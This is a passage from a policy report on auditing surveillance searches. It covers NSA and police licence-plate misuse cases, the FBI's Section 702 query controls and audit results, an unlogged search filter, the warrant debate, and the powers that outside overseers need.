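| Suspicion of a woman whose calls he was intercepting | 1 | About five years |
| Not explained | 2 | About a year; not stated |

In the case discovered fastest, a service member searched for six email addresses of a former girlfriend on his first day with access, and a routine review found the searches four days later. In the case discovered slowest, an employee looked up his girlfriend's number in 2004 "out of curiosity" and told nobody until he was due for a polygraph in 2011. He had also tried his own home number, but the system blocked that search because the number belonged to a U.S. person. Unlike an audit, an automatic block like this prevents the harm.

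All four cases that audits caught were searches of data the NSA already had. In four other cases, employees had ordered the system to start collecting someone's communications, which is more intrusive, and the agency learned of each one from a person. The audits may have concentrated on searches, though the letter does not explain the difference. Auditing may also have improved, since the four cases it caught all date from 2005 or later.

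The letter's twelve cases in a decade, a seemingly small number for such a large agency, could include only misuse that somebody had discovered. The employee who kept quiet for seven years would not have been counted if he had left the agency in 2010. In 2018 the inspector general also reported improper searches of U.S. persons' data, according to EPIC's *NSA Inspector General Issues First Unclassified Report* (2018).

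### Police searches of licence-plate readers

American police logs provide better public evidence, because outsiders have obtained many of them through public-records requests. The company Flock Safety runs more than 120,000 roadside cameras that record passing cars. Officers can search for a number plate without a warrant, and the system logs each search with a stated reason. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) found that at least 50 officers had been charged with or accused of misusing plate readers by authorities, including 46 in connection with Flock's system.

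A Milwaukee officer allegedly searched for two people's license plates 179 times between late March and late May 2025. The Wisconsin Law Journal (2026) reported that the department took no action until December, when one of the drivers checked Have I Been Flocked, a website that publishes the logs, and complained. By then, the log had contained the evidence for more than eight months. In FOX6's *Milwaukee police audit shows Flock camera uses, possible misuse*, a Flock representative said the company had built an "immutable audit log" from the start, but a log doesn't help if nobody reads it. The department has since admitted that its old audit system failed, according to TMJ4, and has cut off most officers' access.

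The officer gave his reason as "investigation", which the Wisconsin Examiner found was the most common reason in Wisconsin's logs in early 2025. An auditor who drew one of his searches at random would have had no cause to question it. A list of plates that any single officer had searched for more than 50 times would have included both drivers' plates.

In another case, a police chief in Georgia searched for his former girlfriend's and her daughter's license plates about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. He eventually told his former girlfriend that he had looked her up, but claimed to have done it only once. She learned the rest from the same website months later. The Washington Post reports that his searches spanned about 13 months. Simple rules flagging repeated or late-night searches would have caught him, but an alert sent to his own department might have gone to him.

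Many of the reasons police log for license plate searches give auditors nothing to check. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that in Norfolk, Virginia, three entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years, and that nobody noticed one officer repeatedly typing "la la la la". Its publisher, the Institute for Justice, is suing the city. TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026) gives "LMAO" and "idk" as further examples. The digital rights group EFF examined millions of searches and concluded that police had moved beyond specific investigations.

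Vague reasons also make a random sample less likely to reveal violations. If auditors can't test a third of 2,995 entries, the chance of finding a violation at a rate of 0.1% falls from 95% to about 86%, assuming that abuse is no more common among the vague entries. It probably is more common among them, which would lower the chance further. Auditors should therefore count an untestable reason as a failure, which would also give staff a motive to write better ones.

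A plausible reason may still be false. The Washington Post reported that a Wisconsin officer accused of checking whether his girlfriend had visited an abortion clinic had labelled his searches "welfare" checks. The ACLU of Oregon objects that no mechanism ensures that the logged reasons are accurate. Flock has since replaced the free-text field with a menu, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*. The menu will prevent nonsense entries such as "la la la la", but it will also make an improper search look just like a proper one.

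### What automated auditing found

In April 2026 Flock introduced an optional tool that flags unusual searches, such as repeated queries for one vehicle. WKBW's *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* reported that about a third of Flock's customers had turned it on by August. Dozens of cases followed in Georgia, some dating back to 2024. In one, a former sheriff's office employee allegedly used the office's system more than 60 times in three weeks after leaving, according to *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026). In Conyers, an audit caught a dispatch supervisor within about three months of her first improper search.

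It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the software, because police departments were also facing angry residents and reporters at the time. Flock points out that departments identified more misuse after it introduced the tool. The ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* replies that nobody has independently evaluated the tool. The increase in cases is good evidence that the tool catches some abuse that departments had been missing, but it doesn't show what share of abuse the tool catches.

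Officials also disagree about what the cases show. Savannah's mayor said that "the safeguards worked" after the tool led to the firing of six employees, Croft reports. In Hall County, Gainesville Times' *New records reveal more about 7 Hall sheriff's employees who left* (2026) counted seven employees fired or forced out. After an audit there, the sheriff said that both the police and Flock had failed, according to CBS News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired* (2026). The sheriff has the better argument for the years before the audits, when the logs existed but few departments examined them closely. One Hall County deputy had run ten searches on behalf of a co-worker who had no access, according to the Institute for Justice. A rule that looks for officers searching for their own relatives would miss such searches.

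False positives are common too. WSB-TV's *Police tighten Flock camera policy, one chief says* (2026) reported that the tool flagged 32 searches in seven months in McDonough, Georgia, and that the department decided all of them were proper. That may well be right, but the department was judging its own officers. It began requiring a case number for every search only after the review, so its staff probably had to work out the purpose of some searches months later.

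Atlanta's police examined 115,578 searches and flagged 79, or 0.07%, for investigation. *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* (Abusaid, 2026) reported the city's warning that a flag does not prove a violation. An improper search may also go unflagged. Yet by November the department was presenting the other 99.93% as within policy, according to *Atlanta police audit finds majority of Flock searches complied with policy* (95.5 WSB, 2026). To support that claim, the department would have to show how it tested the 115,499 searches it did not flag. In September the police chief expected to resolve the 79 flagged searches within 60 days, but in November the department again expected to need up to 60 days.

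Rankin and Lauer (2026) report in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* that Flock is making the tool and case numbers compulsory by the end of 2026, and that the system will lock out a flagged officer until the department has reviewed the search. An intelligence agency should be careful about copying the lockouts. The invented detector with 1.6% precision would lock out about 20 analysts every working day, nearly all of them wrongly and some perhaps during an emergency. Reserving lockouts for the most suspicious patterns and sending the rest to an auditor would be safer.

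Outsiders have lost much of their ability to check the records. Have I Been Flocked quotes a police reply stating that, since 11 December 2025, the logs that departments share have omitted officers' names and number plates, to protect officers and active investigations. Those are legitimate concerns, but a driver can no longer find a stalker by looking up a plate in such a log. The site's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* also alleges that entries differed between downloads of the same published log. The export software may have caused the differences, and lodging hashes with an outside body would help to show whether the original log had changed.

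### Failures that leave no entry

Some violations are failures to act, which a log of searches will not record. In Britain, MI5 has to delete intercepted material when it no longer needs it, but for years it kept data in a computer system without adequate controls on copying and deletion. During this time, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors regularly visited MI5 and reviewed warrants and samples of the written reasons for using data. MI5 was also required to report its own errors. But the commissioner did not learn the extent of the problem until MI5 disclosed it in February 2019.

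The public learned more that summer because Liberty, a civil liberties group, was already suing the government over surveillance. In January 2023 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence agencies, ruled that MI5 had held data unlawfully since late 2014, more than four years before insiders told the commissioner. The commissioner's office has since paid much more attention to how agencies store and delete data. An inspector can look for this kind of failure by choosing old records that should no longer exist and searching every system for copies.

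The FBI also relies heavily on staff to report their own violations. Its lightest form of inquiry, an assessment (unrelated to an impact assessment), can be opened without specific facts suggesting a crime. The bureau opened and closed about 127,000 of these between 2018 and 2024. Over roughly the same period, staff reported about 160 substantial breaches of the rules, according to GAO's *FBI Investigative Activities* (2026), a restricted report by Congress's auditors that the Cato Institute put online.

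Justice Department reviewers found far more problems per case. In 988 assessments and tips that agents had decided not to pursue, about 5% lacked a sufficient authorised purpose and about 7% involved investigative methods the rules did not allow. Those percentages can't be applied to all 127,000, because the reviewers examined only national security cases and some of their findings may have been too minor to count as substantial breaches. But the FBI's compliance unit compared self-reports with audit results and also concluded that staff were underreporting.

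The undercount can perpetuate itself because the FBI uses self-reports to help decide which subjects its internal auditors examine. If agents report few problems with assessments, auditors may leave assessments out of their audits and so find few problems with them. Justice Department reviewers visit each field office only about every four years, so an error can go unnoticed for that long. The reviewers also tend to find the same mistakes repeatedly. In 2023, they made the same recommendation about authorised purposes to eight of the 15 offices they visited, but the FBI did not pass it on to the other offices. The FBI has agreed to GAO's recommendations to share such findings and look for alternatives to self-reporting.

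### A procedure for auditors

For the agency with a million searches a year, two full-time auditors could carry out these steps:

1. **Reconcile the log.** Compare it with the database's separate record of searches and investigate any mismatch. This comes first because a sample can't include a missing entry.
2. **Choose the entries.** Draw 2,995 at random, add every search in the most sensitive categories, and investigate the automated flags. Together these take about 2,800 hours, which leaves more than 500 for the other steps.
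3. **Test the stated reasons.** Open the case file and find the fact that the analyst cited. Check that it was in the file before the search and that the analyst was working on the case.
4. **Escalate suspected abuse.** Send it to someone outside the analyst's chain of command, with a deadline for a decision. Suspend the deletion of relevant records and examine the analyst's other searches.
5. **Publish the counts.** Give the number of searches, the number checked by each method, the violations found, the cases still open and how long each violation went unnoticed. Include misuse that came to light in other ways, because the audit missed it.

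The agency should publish the random and targeted results separately. If auditors find 80 violations among 5,080 flagged searches and three in the random sample of 2,995, the best estimate of the overall violation rate is about 0.1%, or 1,000 searches a year. The 1.6% rate among flagged searches measures only how precise the flags are.

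## How the FBI's controls on searching intercepted messages performed

Between 2019 and 2024 the FBI introduced written reasons, lawyers' approval and a full audit for its searches of intercepted messages, largely because a court kept finding violations. The court and several inspectors have published a lot about what happened, which makes this an unusually well-documented test of such controls at an intelligence agency.

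The test concerns ordinary search tools that return exact matches, not modern AI. The published results can show whether staff follow search rules and whether auditors notice when they don't, but not whether a reviewer would catch a model's mistakes.

### Section 702 and the query standard

Section 702, added to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act in 2008, lets the government obtain the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from U.S. communications companies. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves the rules for this collection once a year. The government may not target a U.S. person, but the foreigners it targets also communicate with Americans, so the collection includes Americans' messages.

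The FBI receives only material relevant to its full national security investigations. In 2024 this material covered 3.67% of the programme's targets, or about 11,000 people, according to *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), which Congress ordered from the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. Between 1,500 and 2,500 FBI staff searched the material in the year the review covers.

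A search that uses a term identifying an American is a "U.S. person query". Critics call it a backdoor search, because no judge approved reading that American's messages. Every query must meet three conditions, whomever it concerns:

- Purpose: the person searching must be looking for foreign intelligence.
- Justification: specific facts must make it reasonably likely that the search will find some.
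- Design: the search must be narrow enough not to bring up other information unnecessarily.

Suppose an FBI agent finds the telephone number of a machine-shop owner in Ohio on an invoice from a foreign broker who supplies the missile programme. A search for that number probably meets all three conditions. A search for the owner's surname alone might not meet the design condition if the name is common. A search for all 40 of the shop's employees would not meet the justification condition unless the agent had a fact about each of them that justified the search. A search meant only to find out whether the owner cheats on taxes would not meet the purpose condition.

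### How the rules tightened

For several years, Justice Department audits found no significant problems. From about 2016 they found a growing number of improper queries, many of them in batch jobs, in which a user runs a list of names for one shared reason. In 2018 the surveillance court ruled that the FBI's practice violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. The FBI did not make its staff write down why each U.S. person query was justified, and the court pointed out that the CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center already did.

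The FBI's response in 2019 was fairly weak. It changed its software to prompt users to label each search term as a U.S. person or not and, for U.S. persons, to choose a reason from a menu or write one. Justice Department reviewers later reported searches for people arrested during the protests of summer 2020, members of Congress, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. In 2021 they found over 60,000 mislabelled queries, more than 90% of which were U.S. person queries labelled as something else. In September 2021, the court called it "questionable" whether choosing a reason from a menu produced a written statement of facts.

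Most of the changes that followed are in this table.

| Date | New control |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | A lawyer approves any batch that would produce 100 or more queries |
| June and August 2021 | Searches leave out Section 702 data unless the user chooses to include it |
| Autumn 2021 | Users write their own reason instead of choosing one from a menu |
| March 2022 | Senior officials approve searches about politicians and journalists |
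| June 2023 | Staff who repeatedly break the rules through negligence face escalating penalties |
| September 2023 | A lawyer approves every batch; users write the reason before the search runs |
| April 2024 | A lawyer approves every U.S. person query; the Justice Department audits them all |

Congress imposed the last two of these controls in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which also turned most of the earlier ones into law.

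Much of the fall in violations came from a change of default. Until the summer of 2021, an agent who ran a general search of the FBI's databases also searched Section 702 data unless the agent opted out. The FBI chose this default to reduce the risk of missing a threat, but it led many staff to break the query standard without knowing that they had searched intercepted messages. Excluding Section 702 data by default prevented most of these violations without requiring staff to show better judgement.

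The 100-query threshold was a volume trigger of the kind discussed earlier. Justice Department reviewers had traced tens of thousands of improper queries to batch jobs between 2019 and 2021. Removing the threshold in 2023, so that every batch needed approval, also ended any advantage in splitting a large batch into smaller ones. Since then the reviewers, who examine every batch, have found only two batch queries that failed the standard. But staff now rarely run batches, with five between March and May 2025, down from 51 in the same months of 2022. The approval rule seems to have worked partly by discouraging their use.

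The FBI closed another gap in September 2023, when its system began requiring users to enter text in the field for a written reason before running a U.S. person query. Until then, users could run the query first and explain it afterwards, as long as they did so before opening the messages. Some used workarounds to open them without ever entering a reason. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board staff's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) adds that users could also see the messages' metadata without entering a reason.

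The approval step is weaker than it could be because the lawyer approves the query outside the search system. The agent types the lawyer's name and the date into the search system, and auditors later compare these with an approval form in a separate case-management system. Several witnesses told the Inspector General that the FBI should build the form into the search system, but the main system, which staff described as "clunky" and "brittle", is too old.

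### Results of the first full audit

From April 2024, the Justice Department's National Security Division examined every query the FBI labelled as a U.S. person query. Of the 9,089 queries in the first year, 127 broke the rules, a compliance rate of 98.6%.

| What went wrong | Queries |
|---|---|
| Failed the query standard: typing error | 37 |
| Failed the query standard: agent left out a limit, such as a type of case | 13 |
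| Failed the query standard: too few facts | 18 |
| No lawyer's approval | 49 |
| No deputy director's approval for a search about the media | 7 |
| Inadequate written reason | 3 |
| Total | 127 |

The 68 queries that failed the standard are the more serious group, although over half were typing errors. A misspelt name fails because the agent has no facts about anyone with that spelling. Such errors matter because an agent who gets one digit of a telephone number wrong may bring up a stranger's messages. Only 18 queries, or 0.2% of the total, failed because someone misjudged the evidence. Most of these lacked facts linking the search term to a suspect, or the suspect to a foreign power. Of the 49 queries without a lawyer's approval, 23 came in the first two months, when the requirement was new.

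The share of reviewed queries that failed the standard fell from about 9.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022 and 0.7% in the audited year. The earlier figures come from samples of field offices, so one person's errors could distort them. Between December 2023 and May 2024, 5.29% of the reviewed queries broke a rule of some kind, but PCLOB notes that the figure would have been 1.61% without a single analyst's errors. Even so, this kind of distortion would be unlikely to explain such a large fall since 2021.

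It is much harder to tell which control caused the change. The FBI introduced so many within a few years that the Inspector General did not try to measure them individually. Justice Department lawyers thought that having to write a reason made staff think about the standard before searching, which is plausible. The written reasons also made auditing easier. For queries about foreigners, which need no written reason, auditors often have to ask staff to recall why they ran a search weeks or months earlier.

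The 98.6% also depends on the judgement of one group of lawyers. The Inspector General accepted the National Security Division's decisions on which queries were lawful, without examining individual queries. The division is independent of the FBI and has reported the FBI's violations to the court for years, so there is little reason to suspect a cover-up. But it could have made the same mistakes as the FBI lawyers who approved the queries. If it had wrongly cleared 1% of the queries, the Inspector General would probably have found at least one of them by reassessing a random sample of about 300.

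The FBI's own auditors checked the same queries, but the unit responsible had three employees and three contractors, with more than a dozen posts vacant. In March 2025 the FBI told the audit office that it would lose its independent status and become part of another division. The office's head resigned the next month.

### Queries with the wrong label

The full audit covered only queries that staff had labelled as U.S. person queries. If an agent labels an American as a foreigner, the agent can run the query without a lawyer's approval or a written reason, and the full audit does not cover that query.

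To check for this, the division drew a random sample of 498 queries from May and June 2024 that were labelled as not concerning U.S. persons. Four broke the rules (0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2%). Two of the four were U.S. person queries with the wrong label (0.4% of the sample, with an interval of about 0.05% to 1.4%). If the FBI ran 100,000 such queries a year (an invented number), between 50 and 1,400 searches for Americans would have been run without the safeguards. Fifty would be trivial compared with the 9,089 labelled queries, but 1,400 would not.

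The division also checked 10,667 queries labelled as foreign at 18 field offices and one part of headquarters. It found 149 violations, including 64 mislabelled U.S. person queries. A few users were responsible for many of the violations. One ran 43 improper queries to find and remove spam. Another, who was following outdated guidance, accounted for 37 of the 66 mislabelled queries found across the two reviews. Auditors who group violations by user can find such patterns, which an overall percentage hides, and correct them by talking to the person involved.

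Most, but not all, mislabelling appears to be accidental. Between June 2023 and November 2024 the FBI ruled on more than 800 possible breaches under its penalty rules and found six cases of negligence. In one of these, an employee had a good enough reason to search for an American but labelled the query as foreign to avoid writing the reason down. The FBI suspended all six employees' access and retrained them. It referred one other person for investigation of suspected deliberate or reckless misconduct in searches about members of the media.

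### Refusals that nobody recorded

Searches about elected officials, candidates, political organisations and the media need the deputy director's personal approval. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he read each request in detail and turned down several because of how the search would look or because the FBI could get the information less intrusively. Another witness remembered "two or three" refusals. Some requests waited for weeks or months.

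Nobody can check these recollections, because the FBI records only the requests it approves. An overseer therefore can't calculate a refusal rate or see what kind of search the deputy director considers excessive. The Inspector General recommended recording every request. The FBI replied that this would take additional resources without protecting anyone's privacy. The Inspector General answered that a spreadsheet in the deputy director's office would be enough, since the requests did not seem numerous.

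The record would be more useful now than it was then. According to PCLOB, queries in the sensitive categories, which also include religious organisations, rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025. The rise could reflect more threats against politicians, more interest in political opponents, or more careful labelling. Dan Bongino, who became deputy director in March 2025, declined the Inspector General's request for an interview.

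### Why the number of queries fell

The FBI's U.S. person queries have fallen by more than 99% since their peak. Each year in the table runs from December to November.

| Year | U.S. person queries |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 peak came mostly from one investigation into Russian attempts to break into US infrastructure, in which one user ran several huge batches of searches for possible victims. The later fall came largely from the new default, so these figures do not measure self-restraint. Before the change, an ordinary search of the FBI's files counted as a Section 702 query even if the agent had no interest in intercepted messages. The surveillance court said in April 2022 that the change was the "only apparent explanation" for the drop, but the threshold for batches began in the same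 summer as the new default, and the Russian batches had ended.

The new default still protected people, because the searches no longer brought up their messages. But it didn't change many agents' minds about whom to search for. PCLOB asked for data on how the default had affected searches about foreigners, which would have helped to separate the causes. The FBI could not provide the data because it had shut down an important system and lost the staff who might have reconstructed the figures.

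Different counting methods also make the figures hard to compare. The official series removes duplicates, so an agent who searches for the same email address ten times adds one to the total. An older method counted every search. Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics* points out that the 2022 total was about 200,000 under the older method, so part of the apparent drop to 57,094 in 2023 comes from the change in counting. Under the newer method, the 2022 total was 119,383. The 9,089 queries in the audit include duplicates, which partly explains why that number is higher than either neighbouring annual total.

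The 90% fall between 2023 and 2024 is harder to explain, because the new default was already two years old. The FBI's removal of Section 702 data from one of its search systems in September 2023 may have contributed. Compulsory approval of every U.S. person query began in April 2024. Queries rose 34% in 2025, based on the numbers in an FBI letter to Congress reported in Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026).

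### Audit fatigue

Some FBI and Justice Department staff worry that the controls now deter searches that agents ought to run. They told the Inspector General about "audit fatigue", which comes from answering the same questions from two sets of auditors. They also said colleagues feared "FISA jail", a nickname for the penalties, and had decided that "the juice is not worth the squeeze". Many queries return nothing, so an agent may see little benefit in filling in a long form.

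The evidence for this is mostly second-hand. None of the interviewees who run queries said they were reluctant to do so, though several had heard that others were. Nobody at the FBI or the Justice Department has analysed why the number of queries fell. At one medium-sized field office, lawyers have approved every Section 702 query since June 2023, including those about foreigners. Staff there said the lawyers had not been overburdened and the agents liked the "top cover", presumably because a lawyer shares the blame if an auditor objects.

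Still, it is reasonable to worry that agents will skip necessary searches, because they may then miss an attack and the log won't record the omission. The FBI could test whether this happens by giving experienced agents a set of old cases, some of which clearly called for a query, and asking what they would do. This would be more informative than asking agents whether they have heard of someone who is afraid to search.

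Justice Department officials also told PCLOB about anecdotal reports that some agents read through the collected messages by hand instead of searching them. This would be slow and could defeat the purpose of the controls. An agent who scrolls through a foreign target's mail may read more Americans' messages than one who searches for a single address, without needing the approval and written reason that a search requires.

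To make compliance easier, the FBI's auditors developed a "Query Assistant", which scores a proposed search as low, medium or high risk and explains why. Staff were to get it in August 2025. One witness worried that agents would drop a proper query because the tool had scored it as high risk, which would be a form of automation bias.

### The filter that nobody logged

In the missile programme example, the agent could open the foreign broker's messages without approval, because queries about foreigners don't need it. At the time, the FBI's main search system offered a filter listing the "participants" who had been in contact with the broker. The agent could pick the Ohio shop owner from the list and see only that person's messages with the broker.

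Using the filter gives much the same result as a U.S. person query, but the FBI did not treat it as one. The software therefore did not require a lawyer's approval or a written reason, and it kept no record that the agent had used the filter, so the auditors had nothing to examine.

The National Security Division learned of the filter in or around August 2024. Its lawyers have no access to the search system, but they sometimes watch FBI staff use it during visits and training, and have found other troublesome functions that way. The division told the court promptly and concluded after several months of study that using the filter counted as a query. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed the system to record each use and show the usual prompts, and later switched the filter back on.

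By then the division had no historical data on how agents had used the filter, so nobody could check whether each use had been proper. The division assessed that "most, but not necessarily all" uses would have met the query standard if the original search had, because the filter only narrowed the results. It also thought that agents had probably run U.S. person queries this way without the approval, reason and record that the law required. It found no sign that anyone had used the filter for a sensitive search, but the lack of records makes this weak evidence that nobody had.

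The 98.6% compliance rate can't include any of this. It is the share of proper queries among those the system recorded as U.S. person queries, and the filter searches were never in that total. If each unlogged search for an American broke at least the approval rule, the true rate would depend almost entirely on how many there were:

| Unlogged searches for Americans | Overall compliance |
|---|---|
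| 0 | 98.6% |
| 100 | 97.5% |
| 1,000 | 88.8% |
| 9,000 | 49.5% |

These numbers are invented because the real one is unknown. The other official rates don't establish it either. *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet, gives a rate of 98.9%, but by its own description this covers only queries that the FBI identified and the Justice Department reviewed.

PCLOB considers the filter's privacy risk "likely to have been minimal" because, except in rare circumstances, the filtered messages were mostly ones the first search had already brought up. This is a fair point about how much data the agent could see, but it is less convincing about whom the agent chose to examine. The rules on U.S. person queries exist to make an agent give a reason for singling out an American, and the facts that justify a search for the broker may have nothing to do with the shop owner.

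AI tools could easily create the same gap. The FBI's rules define a query as "the use of one or more terms to retrieve" messages. If an agent asks a model to list the broker's most interesting contacts and it returns a summary about the shop owner, a lawyer could argue that the agent never searched for that person. An agency can avoid this argument by deciding in advance that any function that narrows the material to an identifiable American counts as a query. Someone outside the development team should check every menu and button for such functions before release, because the filter was a visible feature of the main system and still went unrecorded.

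### The court ruling of March 2026

The problem may not have ended with that filter. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants these searches to require court approval, describes a classified March 2026 opinion from the surveillance court. According to its summary of reports in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, the FBI had been using a similar filter without following the 2024 rules, this time apparently with the Justice Department's agreement. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had similar tools.

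This account is the Brennan Center's summary of press reports about an opinion that was still classified when the advocacy group wrote it, so the details could be wrong. If it is broadly right, the published totals for all three agencies are too low for 2025, and the people responsible for the other filters did not learn from the first. The Justice Department would also have taken a different view of a similar tool, after its lawyers had correctly identified the first filter as a query. An outside reader can't judge which view was better without knowing how the tools differ.

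### How the two sides read the record

Officials and their supporters see a system that was broken and now mostly works. PCLOB staff conclude that the 2024 reforms have improved privacy and compliance, and they give nearly as much attention to the danger of too few searches. Nextgov/FCW's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) called this emphasis notable for a body that had historically concentrated on misuse. The board had only one member at the time. The Inspector General was more cautious, finding that widespread improper searching appeared to have stopped but declining to conclude from one year that the problem was "entirely in the past".

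Critics reply that nobody knows how many searches the FBI ran or how many were proper. Just Security argues that the filter put a category of searches outside the rules in the year that was supposed to prove the reforms worked. It also objects to using 2021 as the baseline, since almost any number looks small next to that year's three million queries. It argues that a judge should have to approve searches for Americans' messages, except in urgent cases. The House of Representatives rejected such a requirement by one vote in 2024.

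The fall in queries has weakened one argument against warrants. The government used to say that courts could not cope with 200,000 applications a year, but they could probably cope with 7,413. Just Security estimates that letting the FBI first check whether an American had been in contact with a target would remove between 62% and 98% of those applications. It adds that agents would have less reason to fear a penalty, because a weak application would at worst be refused.

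A warrant rule would give the decision to someone outside the executive branch, which none of the FBI's reforms did. But it would not have caught use of the filter, because an agent who doesn't think of an action as a query won't ask a judge for a warrant or a lawyer for approval. Critics are right that the official figures leave out an unknown number of searches, though agents did become much more careful with the searches that were logged, as the government says. Both a warrant rule and the present system need a complete list of what counts as a search.

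### The law since June 2026

The 2024 act renewed Section 702 for only two years. As the April 2026 deadline approached, Congress first postponed it by ten days (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). Members who wanted a warrant rule were holding out against a longer renewal. Later attempts at a temporary extension failed, according to ABC News' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026), and the authority lapsed on 12 June.

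The collection continued anyway. *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) explains that the law allows collection until the court's latest yearly approval expires and requires companies to keep handing over data until then. The court gave that approval in March 2026, so it should last until about March 2027.

In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore the law. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to do so through the annual defence bill, before a new Democratic majority that would probably want changes took office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named two Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, among those pressing for renewal. *EFF to Congress*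 (Guariglia, 2026) objected that a decision this important should not be made in a bill Congress has to pass. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, still treated the question as open.

The court approves the rules on queries each year, so they presumably still bind the FBI. But the Justice Department's duty under the 2024 act to check every U.S. person query was due to end on 20 April 2026. The Inspector General had recommended continuing the checks whatever happened to the law, and the FBI said in September 2025 that it would keep working with the department to review all such queries. Unless Congress has extended the duty, the full audit now depends on the FBI's commitment.

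## What outside overseers need

Agencies write their own impact assessments, review records and logs, so the public has to trust the contents unless someone independent can read and test them. For example, nobody outside the government could easily tell if the FBI stopped auditing all its queries about Americans. Miranda Bogen, head of AI governance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, gave a similar warning at an official forum on AI and counterterrorism in July 2024, arguing for outside oversight so that agencies would not "grade their own homework" (*Full Statement of Miranda Bogen*, 2024).

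Several overseers can also rely on the same audits, in which case their agreement provides little more evidence than one overseer's finding would. In 2025 the surveillance court and the Justice Department's Inspector General both found that the FBI's searching had improved, and staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) agreed in 2026. Their conclusions may well be right, but the Inspector General relied on audit reports by the Justice Department and the FBI. PCLOB based its figures on how accurately agencies choose surveillance targets on assessments by the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

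### What an overseer has to be able to do

An overseer needs a legal right to use the agency's systems, not just to read documents about them. Suppose an inspector is checking the tool that looks for people buying parts for a foreign missile programme, and the impact assessment gives its false positive rate as 1%. The inspector can confirm from the documents that somebody measured the rate, but needs an account on a test copy of the tool to enter an honest machine-shop owner's payment records, change the name from Miller to Hosseini and see whether the score rises. Inspectors also need to watch staff at work, which is how Justice Department lawyers found the FBI's unlogged filter.

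An overseer needs someone on staff who knows what to test. Bogen doubted that PCLOB could "look under the hood" of AI systems itself. She wanted it to make sure that agencies had done so and to examine what happened as a result. Her questions included how far staff defer to a tool, what data and tests support its recommendations, and whether its risks are so disproportionate that the agency should stop using it. A lawyer could ask these questions but would need an engineer to judge some of the answers. A panel of technology advisers helps Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, and Canada's review agency has its own technical staff.

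Engineers also need time. If examining each of the CIA's 300 or so AI projects took two inspectors six weeks, a team of ten would need almost seven years to finish.

Overseers can inspect only a few tools, so they have to be free to choose which ones. Suppose 15 of 300 tools have serious faults. Inspectors who pick 20 tools at random have about a 65% chance of picking at least one of these, but the chance may be close to zero if the agency picks the 20.

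Inspectors can choose to examine only the tools they know about, so agencies have to report new tools, and new uses of old ones, before putting them into use. Directive 505 already requires US agencies to enter each model in a shared registry, and giving an overseer a login to it would take very little work.

The overseer also has to be able to tell the public what it found and which of its recommendations the agency rejected, which it can do without revealing operations. For example, Bronskill (2026), in *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*, reported that Canada's military could lawfully collect public information from the internet for intelligence, but that its policy did not deal adequately with the privacy risks. Readers could learn about the policy's problems without being told whom the military was watching.

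### How the national bodies compare

The table gives each body's formal powers. A body can have strong powers and still lack the staff to use them.

| Body | Access | Chooses its own inspections | Can stop an activity | Reports to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: PCLOB | Classified records and staff interviews | Yes, with a quorum | No | Yes, in unclassified versions |
| US: inspectors general | Agency records and staff, and contractors | Yes, though some agency heads can block an inquiry if they tell Congress | No | Often, with redactions |
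| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) | Everything except Cabinet confidences | Yes | No | Yes, in edited versions |
| UK: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Documents and systems | Yes | Judicial commissioners can refuse warrants | Yearly, after the prime minister removes sensitive passages |
| Netherlands: approval body (TIB) and review committee (CTIVD) | Direct access to the services' data for the CTIVD | The CTIVD does; the TIB reviews what ministers send it | The TIB can; the CTIVD can in some cyber investigations | Yes |
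| Germany: Independent Control Council | Documents and systems of the foreign intelligence service | Partly; it must also rule on requests | Yes | Little; it reports mainly to a parliamentary panel in secret |
| New Zealand: Inspector-General | Records, staff and systems | Yes | No | Yes, in unclassified versions |

Overseers with the power to block an agency's activities mostly control how it collects data, not how it analyses it. When a British judicial commissioner approves a warrant to intercept messages, the agency does not have to ask the commissioner about the model that will rank them. France is unusual in requiring approval for the algorithm itself. In most other countries, an agency could replace a simple search with a tool that scores everyone in the data, and these overseers might never have to consider the change.

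Overseers' legal mandates also leave gaps. PCLOB's mandate covers counterterrorism, so a tool that traces buyers for a foreign missile programme might fall outside it. Germany's council supervises the foreign intelligence service's surveillance of communications, while other bodies oversee domestic intelligence.

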